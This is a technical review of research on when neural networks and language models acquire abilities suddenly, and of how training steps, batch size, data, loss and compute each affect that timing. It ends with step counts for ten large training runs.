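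Sudden learning can also happen without noise. Barak and colleagues proved this, assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps, for a simplified network that splits the input into *k* groups, computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. The growth rate of each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so growth keeps accelerating. With four groups of 100 bits and all weights starting at 1, the error stays above 49% for about 96% of the time it takes to solve the task.

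But a precise gradient also allows a much larger step. In a one-neuron example with *n* = 50 bits, of which *k* = 4 are relevant, the first gradient identifies the relevant bits if the batch has roughly *n*^(*k*−1) = 125,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a full two-layer network, Barak and colleagues' proof uses batches of around *n*^*k* examples to find the relevant bits in a single step. Further steps then fit the labels. Parallel computation can therefore replace most of this search, but not the growth of a weak feature in the linear network.

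When Barak and colleagues trained wide networks whose units raise their input to the power *k*, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. It fell faster in wider networks and with larger batches. Wide networks with the more common ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, still had sharp transitions at every batch size.

### Trading width, data and steps

Edelman and colleagues proved a lower bound that combines these resources. Let *r* be the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *m* the number of examples behind each gradient. To find the relevant bits with probability *δ*, gradient training needs roughly

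*r* × *T* × *m* ≥ (*δ*/2) × the number of possible sets,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The bound assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, as large as an estimate from *m* examples might contain. With 100 bits, six of them relevant, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets. A network with 10,000 weights that uses 100 examples per step needs at least 300 steps for an even chance of success. With 1,000 examples per step, the bound falls to 30.

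The product on the left is proportional to training compute, so the bound sets a minimum for compute but no separate minimum for the number of steps. Edelman and colleagues also constructed networks for which the number of steps needed does not grow with the number of bits, as long as the networks have enough width or data.

The effect of width is less consistent in experiments. Barak and colleagues trained networks with widths from one neuron to 3 million on fresh examples. Beyond a certain width, adding neurons no longer reduced the number of training steps needed, although fewer runs were exceptionally slow. Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks on fixed datasets of 100 to 1 million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps.

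The difference in data probably explains the different results. By chance, some neurons begin with weights that suit the task and can identify the relevant bits from fewer examples. A wide network is more likely to contain such a neuron, which is a large advantage when examples are scarce and a smaller one when they are unlimited. Networks also needed many more steps to generalize when the dataset was barely large enough.

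### Features that depend on earlier features

Parity gives no partial credit, but many tasks have easier parts that help with harder ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied targets made of products of a few input variables. Each variable *z* is +1 or −1, and the network does not know which of the *d* inputs matter. Compare

*z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄

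with the last term on its own. In the longer target, the first term reveals *z*₁ directly. Once the network uses *z*₁, the second term has only one unknown variable, and so on up the "staircase". The last term alone offers no such help, so the network has to find all four variables together.

The leap of a target is the largest number of new variables that the network must find at once when it learns the target's terms in the best order. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that training on one fresh example per step takes about *d*^(leap − 1) steps, or about *d* steps if the leap is 1.

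| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ | 1 | *d* | 100 |
| *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ | 4 | *d*³ | 1 million |
| *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄*z*₅*z*₆ | 3 | *d*² | 10,000 |
| *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄*z*₅*z*₆ | 6 | *d*⁵ | 10 billion |

The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing difficulty but not for predicting the length of a run. Adding one intermediate term to the six-variable target reduces the number of steps by a factor of a million. In an experiment with 100 inputs and a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, the error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of variables. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks under restrictive conditions, including normally distributed inputs and separate training of each layer.

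Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite extreme from training on one example per step. In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, they asked what a network can learn from a few steps with huge batches and a very high learning rate. Each input is a list of *d* normally distributed numbers, and the target depends on a few unknown weighted sums of those numbers, called directions.

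In a single step, a batch of about *d* examples can teach the network only one direction. Learning several requires about *d*² examples, and a direction that first appears in a product of three factors requires at least *d*³. Repeated steps are far more economical. With a fresh batch of about *d* examples each time, every step can add directions that build on those the network has already learned. For a three-stage staircase, *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃, with *d* = 1,000, the results imply roughly the following:

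| Method | Steps | Examples per step | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| A few giant steps | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One giant step | 1 | at least 1 billion | at least 1 billion |

Large batches can replace nearly all the steps within a stage with little extra data. Merging the stages into one step is possible in principle but requires an enormous batch, because the network has to detect a product of three unknowns before it has learned any of them. Two directions that depend only on *z*₁ can form in the same step, so the number of giant steps depends on the length of the longest chain of dependencies, not on the number of features. The steps have to be sequential because the useful gradient for the second stage appears only after the weights have changed in the first.

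Directions lie outside the staircase when they appear only in a product of new variables with no simpler term leading to it. No fixed number of these giant steps, each with a fresh batch of about *d* examples, will find them.

### Reusing the same examples

These limits assume fresh data at every step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that two steps on the same batch of about *d* examples are enough for many targets with large leaps. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that, for larger leaps, reuse would lower the number of examples needed only to about *d*^(leap/2).

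After the first step, the network's output on each example depends slightly on that example's label. The second gradient on the same examples therefore contains higher powers of the label, which can correlate with an input direction even when the label does not. For example, if *z* is a standard normal variable and the label is *z*³ − 3*z*, the label is uncorrelated with *z*, but the cube of the label is correlated with it.

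In simulations of this target with 5,000 inputs, Dandi and colleagues used 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the network had a clear correlation with the hidden direction. A network trained on a fresh batch at each step learned nothing over the same period. Under the older theory for training on one example per step, learning the direction takes around *d*² steps, where *d* is the number of inputs, or 25 million steps here.

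This method fails for symmetric targets. If the label is the same for *z* and −*z*, every power of the label is too, so no power correlates with *z*. The method would not help with parity either, because the parity label has only two values, and transforming it just shifts or rescales it.

*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a symmetric case, in which the label is the square of *z* with very large values cut off. Gradient descent that uses the full dataset at every step finds the right direction in about log *d* steps with about *d* examples, while a single pass needs about *d* × log *d* examples. Even with exact gradients from unlimited data, training needs time proportional to log *d* to leave the starting region. This is because a random starting direction overlaps with the right one by only about 1/√*d*, and the overlap then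 grows by a roughly constant factor per step, much like *u* in the linear network. Going from a thousand inputs to a million doubles this time, a much smaller increase than in the leap formula.

The advantage of reuse depends on the training method. Without the cut-off, and with a different loss function, Kovačević and colleagues proved that full-batch training needs at least about as many examples as a single pass. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) came close to the minimum number of examples for polynomial targets, but it trained the layers separately and reused batches on a special schedule. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) points out that changing the loss function can also beat the earlier limits without reuse. The formula *d*^(leap − 1) therefore applies to one way of training and doesn't set a minimum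 number of steps for learning a feature.

### Grokking

With a small fixed dataset, a network can fit its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They called the late improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023 and found that it did the arithmetic using waves of different frequencies, and that this mechanism developed before accuracy on new examples jumped. They used the whole training set for every step, but the jump still came only after thousands of steps.

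Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems for training. To time memorization separately, they gave the same networks equally large datasets with random labels. The number of passes over the data needed to memorize them was about

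12.07 × *e*^(11.1*f*),

where *f* is the share of the network's estimated storage capacity that the dataset would fill. This comes to about 37 passes when *f* is 0.1 and 3,100 when it is 0.5. Larger networks therefore memorize a given dataset faster. Small ones often generalized first and had no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize everything.

Larger primes mean larger datasets, which take longer to memorize. Song and Ye's fitted curves predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They then tested 197 and 199, and no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. More data can therefore remove the delay, although the point where the two times cross predicts the start of grokking only approximately.

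Weight decay offers another explanation for the length of the delay. If the memorized solution has larger weights than the general one, weight decay has to shrink them before the network can switch. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested this idea on one-layer transformers with about 220,000 parameters. The squared size of the weights fell roughly exponentially between memorization and generalization, which gives a delay of about

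ln(starting size / final size) / (2*κηλ*) steps,

where *λ* is the strength of weight decay. The factor *κ* is 1 for plain gradient descent and was about 0.24 for AdamW. With *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 1, a tenfold reduction takes about 4,800 steps. As in the linear network, a slow exponential process produces a sudden change, and the learning rate affects how many steps it takes.

Experiments support much of this relationship. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found that the time to generalization was roughly inversely proportional to both the learning rate and weight decay, though it was longer than this rule predicts at very low learning rates. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks generalized almost immediately at learning rates of 0.003 and above. At 0.0001, a change in an internal measure of curvature preceded grokking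 by about 30,000 steps. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, stronger weight decay helped networks generalize from less data, but too much stopped them from learning.

There is less evidence on batch size. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives a delay whose main term is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, a batch four times larger would halve the number of steps but double the number of examples processed. The delay shrinks because the optimizer divides its updates by the typical size of a gradient, which is smaller in large batches, where there is less noise. AdamW applies weight decay outside that division, so the rule probably doesn't apply directly to it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used full-batch training, where the batch can't grow any further, and still allowed 400,000 to 800,000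 steps for generalization, although these figures are limits on run length rather than measured delays.

The absence of grokking is hard to interpret. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives three possible explanations: the network learned the general solution early, failed to learn useful features, or settled on features that never generalize. A change that eliminates grokking has therefore helped only if the network learned the general solution early.

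### From small networks to language models

The linear network shows that parallel computation cannot shorten every plateau, however much is used, and the giant-step results show that the number of updates needed to learn a feature is not fixed. The parity networks made progress internally while their error stayed flat, so a flat error curve is poor evidence that a network has made no progress.

The step counts do not transfer to large models, because the formulas depend on quantities that nobody has measured for a real ability, such as the strength of a feature or the size of a leap. Natural text, unlike random bits, probably also contains many simple patterns that help a model learn harder ones, which would make most abilities more like a staircase than like parity. Barak and colleagues leave open whether language or programming tasks contain parity-like searches.

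Some findings extend to real data. Edelman and colleagues trained networks on 16 standard tabular classification tasks, and wider networks nearly always did better when examples were scarce, as they had on parity. They did not test whether width or larger batches could replace sequential steps on those tasks.

Work on induction heads comes closer to language models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer with exact gradients and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

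## Sudden learning in language models: steps, tokens or loss

Muşat and colleagues gave their small transformer a list of labeled items and asked it for one of the labels. A longer context therefore meant more wrong answers to choose from, and the induction head formed later. On ordinary text, induction heads usually form in fewer steps when the context is longer, apparently because the model sees more tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues measured this effect together with the effect of batch size, and their experiments are some of the most direct evidence on what determines when a language model forms a particular mechanism.

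### A law for the timing of induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters from scratch many times, each time on 1 billion tokens of web text. In one series, they kept the context length at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences. In the other, they kept the batch size at 16 sequences and varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They added 14 runs with models of 125 million and 350 million parameters, and six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

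To detect induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues gave each saved model a random string of 50 tokens, repeated once. A head's score is the share of its attention during the second copy that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. During training, the best head's score stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off. They fitted three straight lines to this curve and took the first bend as the moment of emergence, so the emergence points they report mark the start of the climb.

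The fitted law is

steps = *e*^13.26 / (*b*^0.37 × *L*^0.62),

where *b* is the batch size in sequences and *L*, here, is the context length in tokens. If the heads always formed after the same number of steps, the exponent on *b* would be 0. If they always formed after the same number of tokens, it would be 1. The estimate of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.45, which excludes both.

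For a context of 1,024 tokens, *L*^0.62 is about 73.5, and *e*^13.26 is about 574,000. A batch of 16 sequences gives 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 steps and 46 million tokens. A batch of 512 gives about 780 steps and 410 million tokens. The larger batch cuts the number of steps by a factor of 3.6 but uses about nine times as many tokens, and therefore about nine times as much compute.

The number of tokens per step doesn't determine the timing either. A batch of 64 sequences of 256 tokens contains as much text as one of 16 sequences of 1,024, but the law gives about 4,000 steps for the first and 2,800 for the second. Some runs never formed induction heads. With a context of 16 tokens, the model still had none after 1 billion tokens, or 3.9 million steps, presumably because such a short stretch of text rarely contains a repeated pair. In a separate experiment with artificial text,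 a tenth of the tokens repeated an earlier one. Induction heads formed when the next token also repeated at least 30% of the time, but not when it did so 20% of the time.

Model size had no measurable effect on the timing (*p* = 0.97). According to the law, induction heads start to form in a Pythia model after about 390 steps and 820 million tokens, whether it has 70 million parameters or 6.9 billion. Training the largest model to that point takes about 100 times as much compute as training the smallest, so no single compute threshold can describe this transition. The result is also weak evidence against the loss hypothesis. Larger models usually reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so if heads formed at a fixed loss, they should form sooner in larger models. The evidence is weak because models of different sizes tend to have similar losses so early in a run, and all the models above 350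 million parameters shared one batch size and one context length.

### A possible floor

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. This flatters the law, since both numbers contain the factor *b* × *L*, which varies enormously between runs. A fairer test is how well the law predicts step counts for runs left out of the fit, where it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. They also repeated six configurations with three random starting points each:

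| Batch (sequences) | Context (tokens) | Steps by the law | Steps observed (average) | Tokens observed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 130 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 430 million |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the number of steps by only 16%. The 2018 trade-off between steps and data, which includes a minimum number of steps, describes the three batch sizes at a context of 1,024 better than the fitted law does. With minimums of about 740 steps and 41 million tokens, it comes within 10% of all three observations. If this trade-off holds, batches of more than a few hundred sequences hardly make induction heads form sooner, however many chips the developer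 has.

The floor of 970 steps is uncertain for two reasons. After the first 100 million tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saved a model only every 100 million tokens, which is every 763 steps at a batch size of 128, so the figure is interpolated between widely spaced checkpoints. They also used the same learning rate for every batch size. Large batches allow higher learning rates, which might have let the large-batch runs form their heads in fewer steps. The exponent is unsettled too: the six repeated configurations give 0.47 instead of 0.37, and fitting the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs, instead of its attention, gives 0.59.

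### Why induction heads may not be typical

Induction heads form very early in training. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start and then rises quickly, so large batches are most wasteful around the time these heads form. For an ability that appears halfway through a run, a larger batch may well need far fewer extra tokens for each step it saves.

The training signal is also unusually plentiful. In Aoyama and colleagues' web text, about 46% of the tokens in a 1,024-token stretch repeat an earlier token, and in 14% of those cases the next token repeats too. So even a batch of 16 sequences contains about 1,000 examples of the pattern. The gradient would be much noisier for a skill that only a few documents in a million demonstrate, so larger batches might save more steps in learning it.

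It isn't clear how much of a model's ability to learn from its context depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues credited them with most of it, but Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt which found that a different set of heads is responsible for learning from worked examples in a prompt. But two members of Aoyama's group had earlier seen a similar effect of batch size on an attention pattern that follows grammar, so the effect has been seen in two mechanisms, both basic.

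### The same recipe, different times

The Pythia experiments by Baherwani and colleagues cover a few more abilities. They tested each model with single prompts, such as a numbered list to continue or a sentence to finish with the correct one of two names, and counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability. For each run, they looked for the first saved checkpoint that passed. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to complete a repeated string, and only runs of smaller models never did.

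Every Pythia model trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so these data cannot separate the effect of steps from that of tokens. Ten runs of the same size acquire the same ability at different times, even though their compute, steps and tokens are identical throughout training. A rule based on those quantities can therefore give at best the probability that a model has an ability. Runs that differ only in their random starting point usually have almost the same loss as well, so a narrow ability probably doesn't appear at an exact loss either. Larger models learned earlier on average, which would fit the loss hypothesis, since they reach a given loss sooner.

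Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the delay. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after an ability appeared into the one just before. This gave the earlier model most of the ability. It could already use the right information but did not yet attend to the right places in the text. In an artificial task with long inputs, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the relevant positions, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of input length.

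So the number of steps needed to learn an ability depends on how hard the architecture and data make the search. In a preliminary test with four starting points, models also tended to learn to complete repeated phrases earlier when they were trained briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text, though this did not consistently help with numbered lists.

### Smooth loss made of sudden steps

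If single abilities appear suddenly, the smooth loss curve needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that a model learns a great many small things at different times. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by recording the loss on each token of a fixed validation text at many checkpoints. They did more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The main run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens.

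A typical token's loss sat on a high plateau, fell within a limited interval and then stayed on a lower plateau. They fitted each one with an S-shaped curve,

loss at step *t* = final level + drop × [1 − σ(*λ*(*t* − *τ*))],

where σ rises from 0 to 1, *τ* is the token's learning time and *λ* sets how abrupt the fall is. A token whose loss drops from 5 to 1 goes from a probability of 0.7% to one of 37%. When Wang and colleagues shifted the curves so that all the learning times coincided, the falls had much the same shape. The learning times themselves were spread very unevenly, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later on. Combining the common shape with that spread reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell.

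Part of this agreement is automatic, because any set of well-fitting curves will add up to the right total. The informative results are that S-curves fit so well and have such similar shapes. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data across 50 tuned runs, and again when they varied model size across 60 runs with the data fixed at 10 billion tokens. More data and bigger models can therefore each trigger the same kind of sudden improvement, which is evidence against any single resource being the cause and is consistent with the loss hypothesis. A sharper test would check whether a given token is always learned at the same total loss, whichever resource the developer increases.

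Wang and colleagues seem to disagree with the Pythia results on timing. They found that the loss on the same token fell at a similar time in three runs with different random seeds. Their model was several times larger than the largest that Baherwani and colleagues studied, and timing may vary less in larger models. Their examples could also be tokens that depend on common patterns.

They then used the learning times to estimate which samples contained many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and showed a small model more of those samples during that interval. Its validation loss fell 11% faster. Steps and tokens still rise together in such an experiment, but it shows that the order of the data changes how many steps and tokens a model needs.

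### Attention circuits in three larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed attention heads through the training of three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu tested ten checkpoints of each model on 2,000 artificial sequences and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct position at least 50 times as much attention as it gave the other positions on average.

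Xu also counted attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever that token is. A head probably does this when it has nothing useful to contribute.

| Model | Tokens per step | Three induction heads present by | Half of all heads are sinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | 6 billion tokens (step 3,000) | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | 23 billion tokens (step 11,000) | 264 billion tokens |
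| OLMoE | 4.2 million | 20 billion tokens (step 5,000) | 419 billion tokens |

Each model has a single batch size, so its token count is proportional to its step count. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much earlier. Pythia and OLMo are more useful to compare because they have the same batch size and about the same number of parameters. Pythia reached three induction heads somewhere between steps 512 and 3,000, and OLMo between steps 5,000 and 11,000. At step 3,000, therefore, Pythia had the heads and OLMo did not, although both had used nearly the same compute. The models differ in training text and architectural details, and either could be responsible.

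Pythia's figure fits the induction-head law if one allows for the different definitions. Under the law, the climb should start at 820 million tokens. Xu found that Pythia's strongest induction head was still weak at 1.1 billion tokens but well above the threshold at 6.3 billion.

In OLMo, the share of attention heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 billion and 264 billion tokens, but it rose gradually in OLMoE, which trained on the same collection of text. Induction heads appeared at least ten times earlier than sinks in both models, so the number of steps one mechanism takes to form is a poor guide to how many another will take.

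Xu's results also suggest that a mechanism can keep changing after a model first acquires it. Only about a third of the heads that counted as induction heads either when the mechanism first formed or at the end of training did so at both times. In OLMo, all the early induction heads remained and others formed later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had lost the pattern almost entirely by the end of training, while other heads had developed it. A behavioural test would have missed this change because the model could complete repeated pairs throughout.

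### Do abilities follow loss?

The hypothesis that abilities follow loss comes mainly from Du and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens. In both sets, scores followed loss regardless of model size. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models showed the same pattern, except that early in its run the largest model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published curves caused this.

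They proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition can account for the older observations. If all the models in a family train on the same number of tokens, loss falls steadily with size, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size.

If an ability appears at a certain loss, it will seem to appear at a fixed number of steps as long as the batch size stays the same, but that number will change with the batch size. For example, suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 in a model with 1 billion parameters. Under Schaipp's first fitted formula, the model reaches that loss after about 27,000 steps and 27 billion tokens with batches of 1 million tokens, and after about 6,600 steps and 66 billion tokens with batches of 10 million. If the loss hypothesis is right, changing the batch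 size should shift the appearance of an ability by exactly as much as it shifts the loss curve. Aoyama and colleagues had the data to test this, but they compared the timing of induction heads with the loss at the end of training, not with the loss when the heads formed.

Later work has mostly supported a strong link between loss and ability, as long as the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama models with Mamba models, which replace attention with another mechanism. After about 8 billion tokens of the same text, models with similar losses also had similar losses on many downstream tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of Meta's OPT models in which loss predicted results on 74 tasks better than size or compute did. But Du and colleagues warn that losses from different texts or tokenizers are not comparable,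 so the figure of 2.2 applies only to their own models.

Experiments that vary batch size are more relevant to the question of steps. Min tested the models from the repeated-data experiments on eight tasks. The scores were noisy, but where they showed a clear trend, the batch size with the lowest loss also had the best scores. This favours the loss hypothesis, because the runs differed greatly in number of steps. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models on identical text with batches of 60 and 240 sequences. With the larger batch, models trained for a quarter as many steps, had a loss about 0.2 higher and scored lower on downstream tests. Either the higher loss or the smaller number of steps could explain the lower scores, and most comparisons of batch sizes have this problem.

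The loss hypothesis also has exceptions. *Nexus* (2026) changed only the optimizer in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and reached nearly the same pretraining loss but better downstream results. Models with equal pretraining loss can also differ in ability after reinforcement learning. The path of training can therefore matter as well as the final loss, although changing the optimizer is not the same as changing the number of steps.

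In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) mixed sentences about invented creatures, with made-up names and properties, into the training of existing models. They tested whether a model would extend a new property from one creature to its closest relative more readily than to others. This task is called "property induction" but has nothing to do with induction heads. Models that had trained for longer before seeing the creatures did better, but larger models did worse, even though they had used more compute and larger models normally have lower losses. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models simply memorize the individual facts. The effect is narrow, but it conflicts with both the compute hypothesis and the loss hypothesis.

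### Is emergence an artefact of the score?

All of this assumes that sudden changes are real, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many are not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while smoother metrics show steady and predictable progress. They were disputing the jumps across model sizes that Wei and colleagues had collected in 2022.

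The arithmetic behind the objection is simple. Suppose a task requires an answer of ten tokens, and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

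A model that improves steadily from one token to the next seems to learn nothing for a long time and then acquire the ability quickly. Smoother scores also help with forecasting. In DataDecide, a collection of experiments described in the 2026 overview, scores based on probabilities made the results on several well-known tests more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final compute.

Du and colleagues replied by rescoring two of their exam tests with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold stayed where it was. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. This score improved before the threshold, but only because the models were learning to be less confident in their guesses. A model that gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than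 that until the threshold.

The studies of training runs support Du and colleagues on this point. Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token jump between neighbouring checkpoints, and Wang and colleagues tracked token losses, which are also smooth scores. A coarse score can even hide a sudden change. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs with the largest batch, the model seemed, judging by accuracy, to have failed to learn repeated pairs. But the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary improved abruptly. Accuracy counts only top choices, so it misses a correct token that rises in the ranking without reaching first place.

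Much of the disagreement arises from what the score averages over. Baherwani and colleagues found that, within one model, different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. An average over thousands of prompts will therefore rise gradually even if the model becomes able to solve each one suddenly, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that nothing sudden happened. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sharp curve across model sizes is also poor evidence of a sudden change inside the models.

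An all-or-nothing test can make a slight rise in loss from a large batch look like a missing ability. If a large-batch model gets each token right 88% of the time instead of 90%, its score on ten-token answers drops from 35% to 28%. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the model lacked some ability because it trained for too few steps.

### Equal loss, different numbers of steps

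Separating the effect of steps from that of loss would require models with the same loss but very different step counts, compared on a broad range of tests. The growing-batch experiment by Merrill and colleagues came close, since two of its runs ended with nearly the same loss although one took 43% fewer steps. But the experiment wasn't designed to detect a modest effect of steps, and it could not have done so with only one run per schedule and a difference of less than 1% between the two runs' answer scores.

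A stronger version would be affordable. Researchers could train a model with 1 billion parameters using batches of 1 million, 4 million and 16 million tokens, tuning the learning rate for each. If the small-batch run uses 100 billion tokens, the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests that the others would need roughly 125 billion and 220 billion to reach the same loss. The step counts would then be about 100,000, 31,000 and 14,000. Matching the losses exactly would be hard, so the researchers should do a few runs of slightly different lengths at each batch size and use them to estimate the test scores at a common loss.

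Each batch size needs repeated runs because test scores vary randomly with the model's starting point. If scores typically vary by one point, detecting a one-point effect of steps with reasonable reliability takes about 16 runs per batch size. The whole set would take roughly 24,000 H100 hours, or about ten days on 100 chips, not counting the tuning and the extra run lengths.

The choice of tests matters as much as the number of runs. Average scores on popular benchmarks follow loss closely and would probably show no difference. Steps are more likely to affect abilities that build on a chain of earlier ones, like the staircases in the small-network experiments, and that involve too few tokens to change the average loss. The tests should include rare and compound skills, score them both by probability and by correct answers, and record when each skill first appears. If the models with 14,000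 steps lacked some of those skills at equal loss and acquired them only with further updates, that would be good evidence that steps matter in their own right. If they matched the others on every test, developers could treat the extra compute as the only drawback of large batches and stop worrying about missing abilities, at least at that scale.

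## What records of large training runs show

Developers' technical reports cover runs far larger than any of the experiments, but they cannot replace a comparison at equal loss, because each new model changes size, data and batch size together. Readers can calculate the number of steps from the number of training tokens and the batch size. For ten well-documented models, the step counts range from 75,000 to 1.2 million and are only loosely related to total compute. Reinforcement learning uses far fewer steps, but each step can take much longer, because the model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them.

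### Step counts for ten models

Most developers increase the batch size during a run, so steps must be counted separately for each stage. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) collects these schedules from published reports. Meta planned 1.2 million steps for Llama 3 405B. The batch size was 4 million tokens very briefly, then 8 million until the model had processed 2.87 trillion tokens, and 16 million after that. The first two stages took about 359,000 steps. The remaining 841,000 steps add about 13.5 trillion tokens, for a total of roughly 16 trillion.

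The table adds newer models from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from the American developer Arcee. The last six rows are open-weight models, and all except Llama 3 are mixture-of-experts models. For mixture-of-experts models, the table counts only the parameters active for each token. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.

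| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | up to 3.2 million | about 100,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3, then 6 million | 75,000 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.5, then 3 million | 700,000 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1, 2, then 4 million | 255,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
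| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 4, 8, then 16 million | 1.2 million | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 13 rising to 63 million | 243,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 231,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 101, then 134 million | 139,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million | at least 424,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
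| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with nearly the same compute, but Chinchilla took more than nine times as many steps and was the better model. Chinchilla was also a quarter of the size and trained on almost five times as much text, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed its advantage to these two differences.

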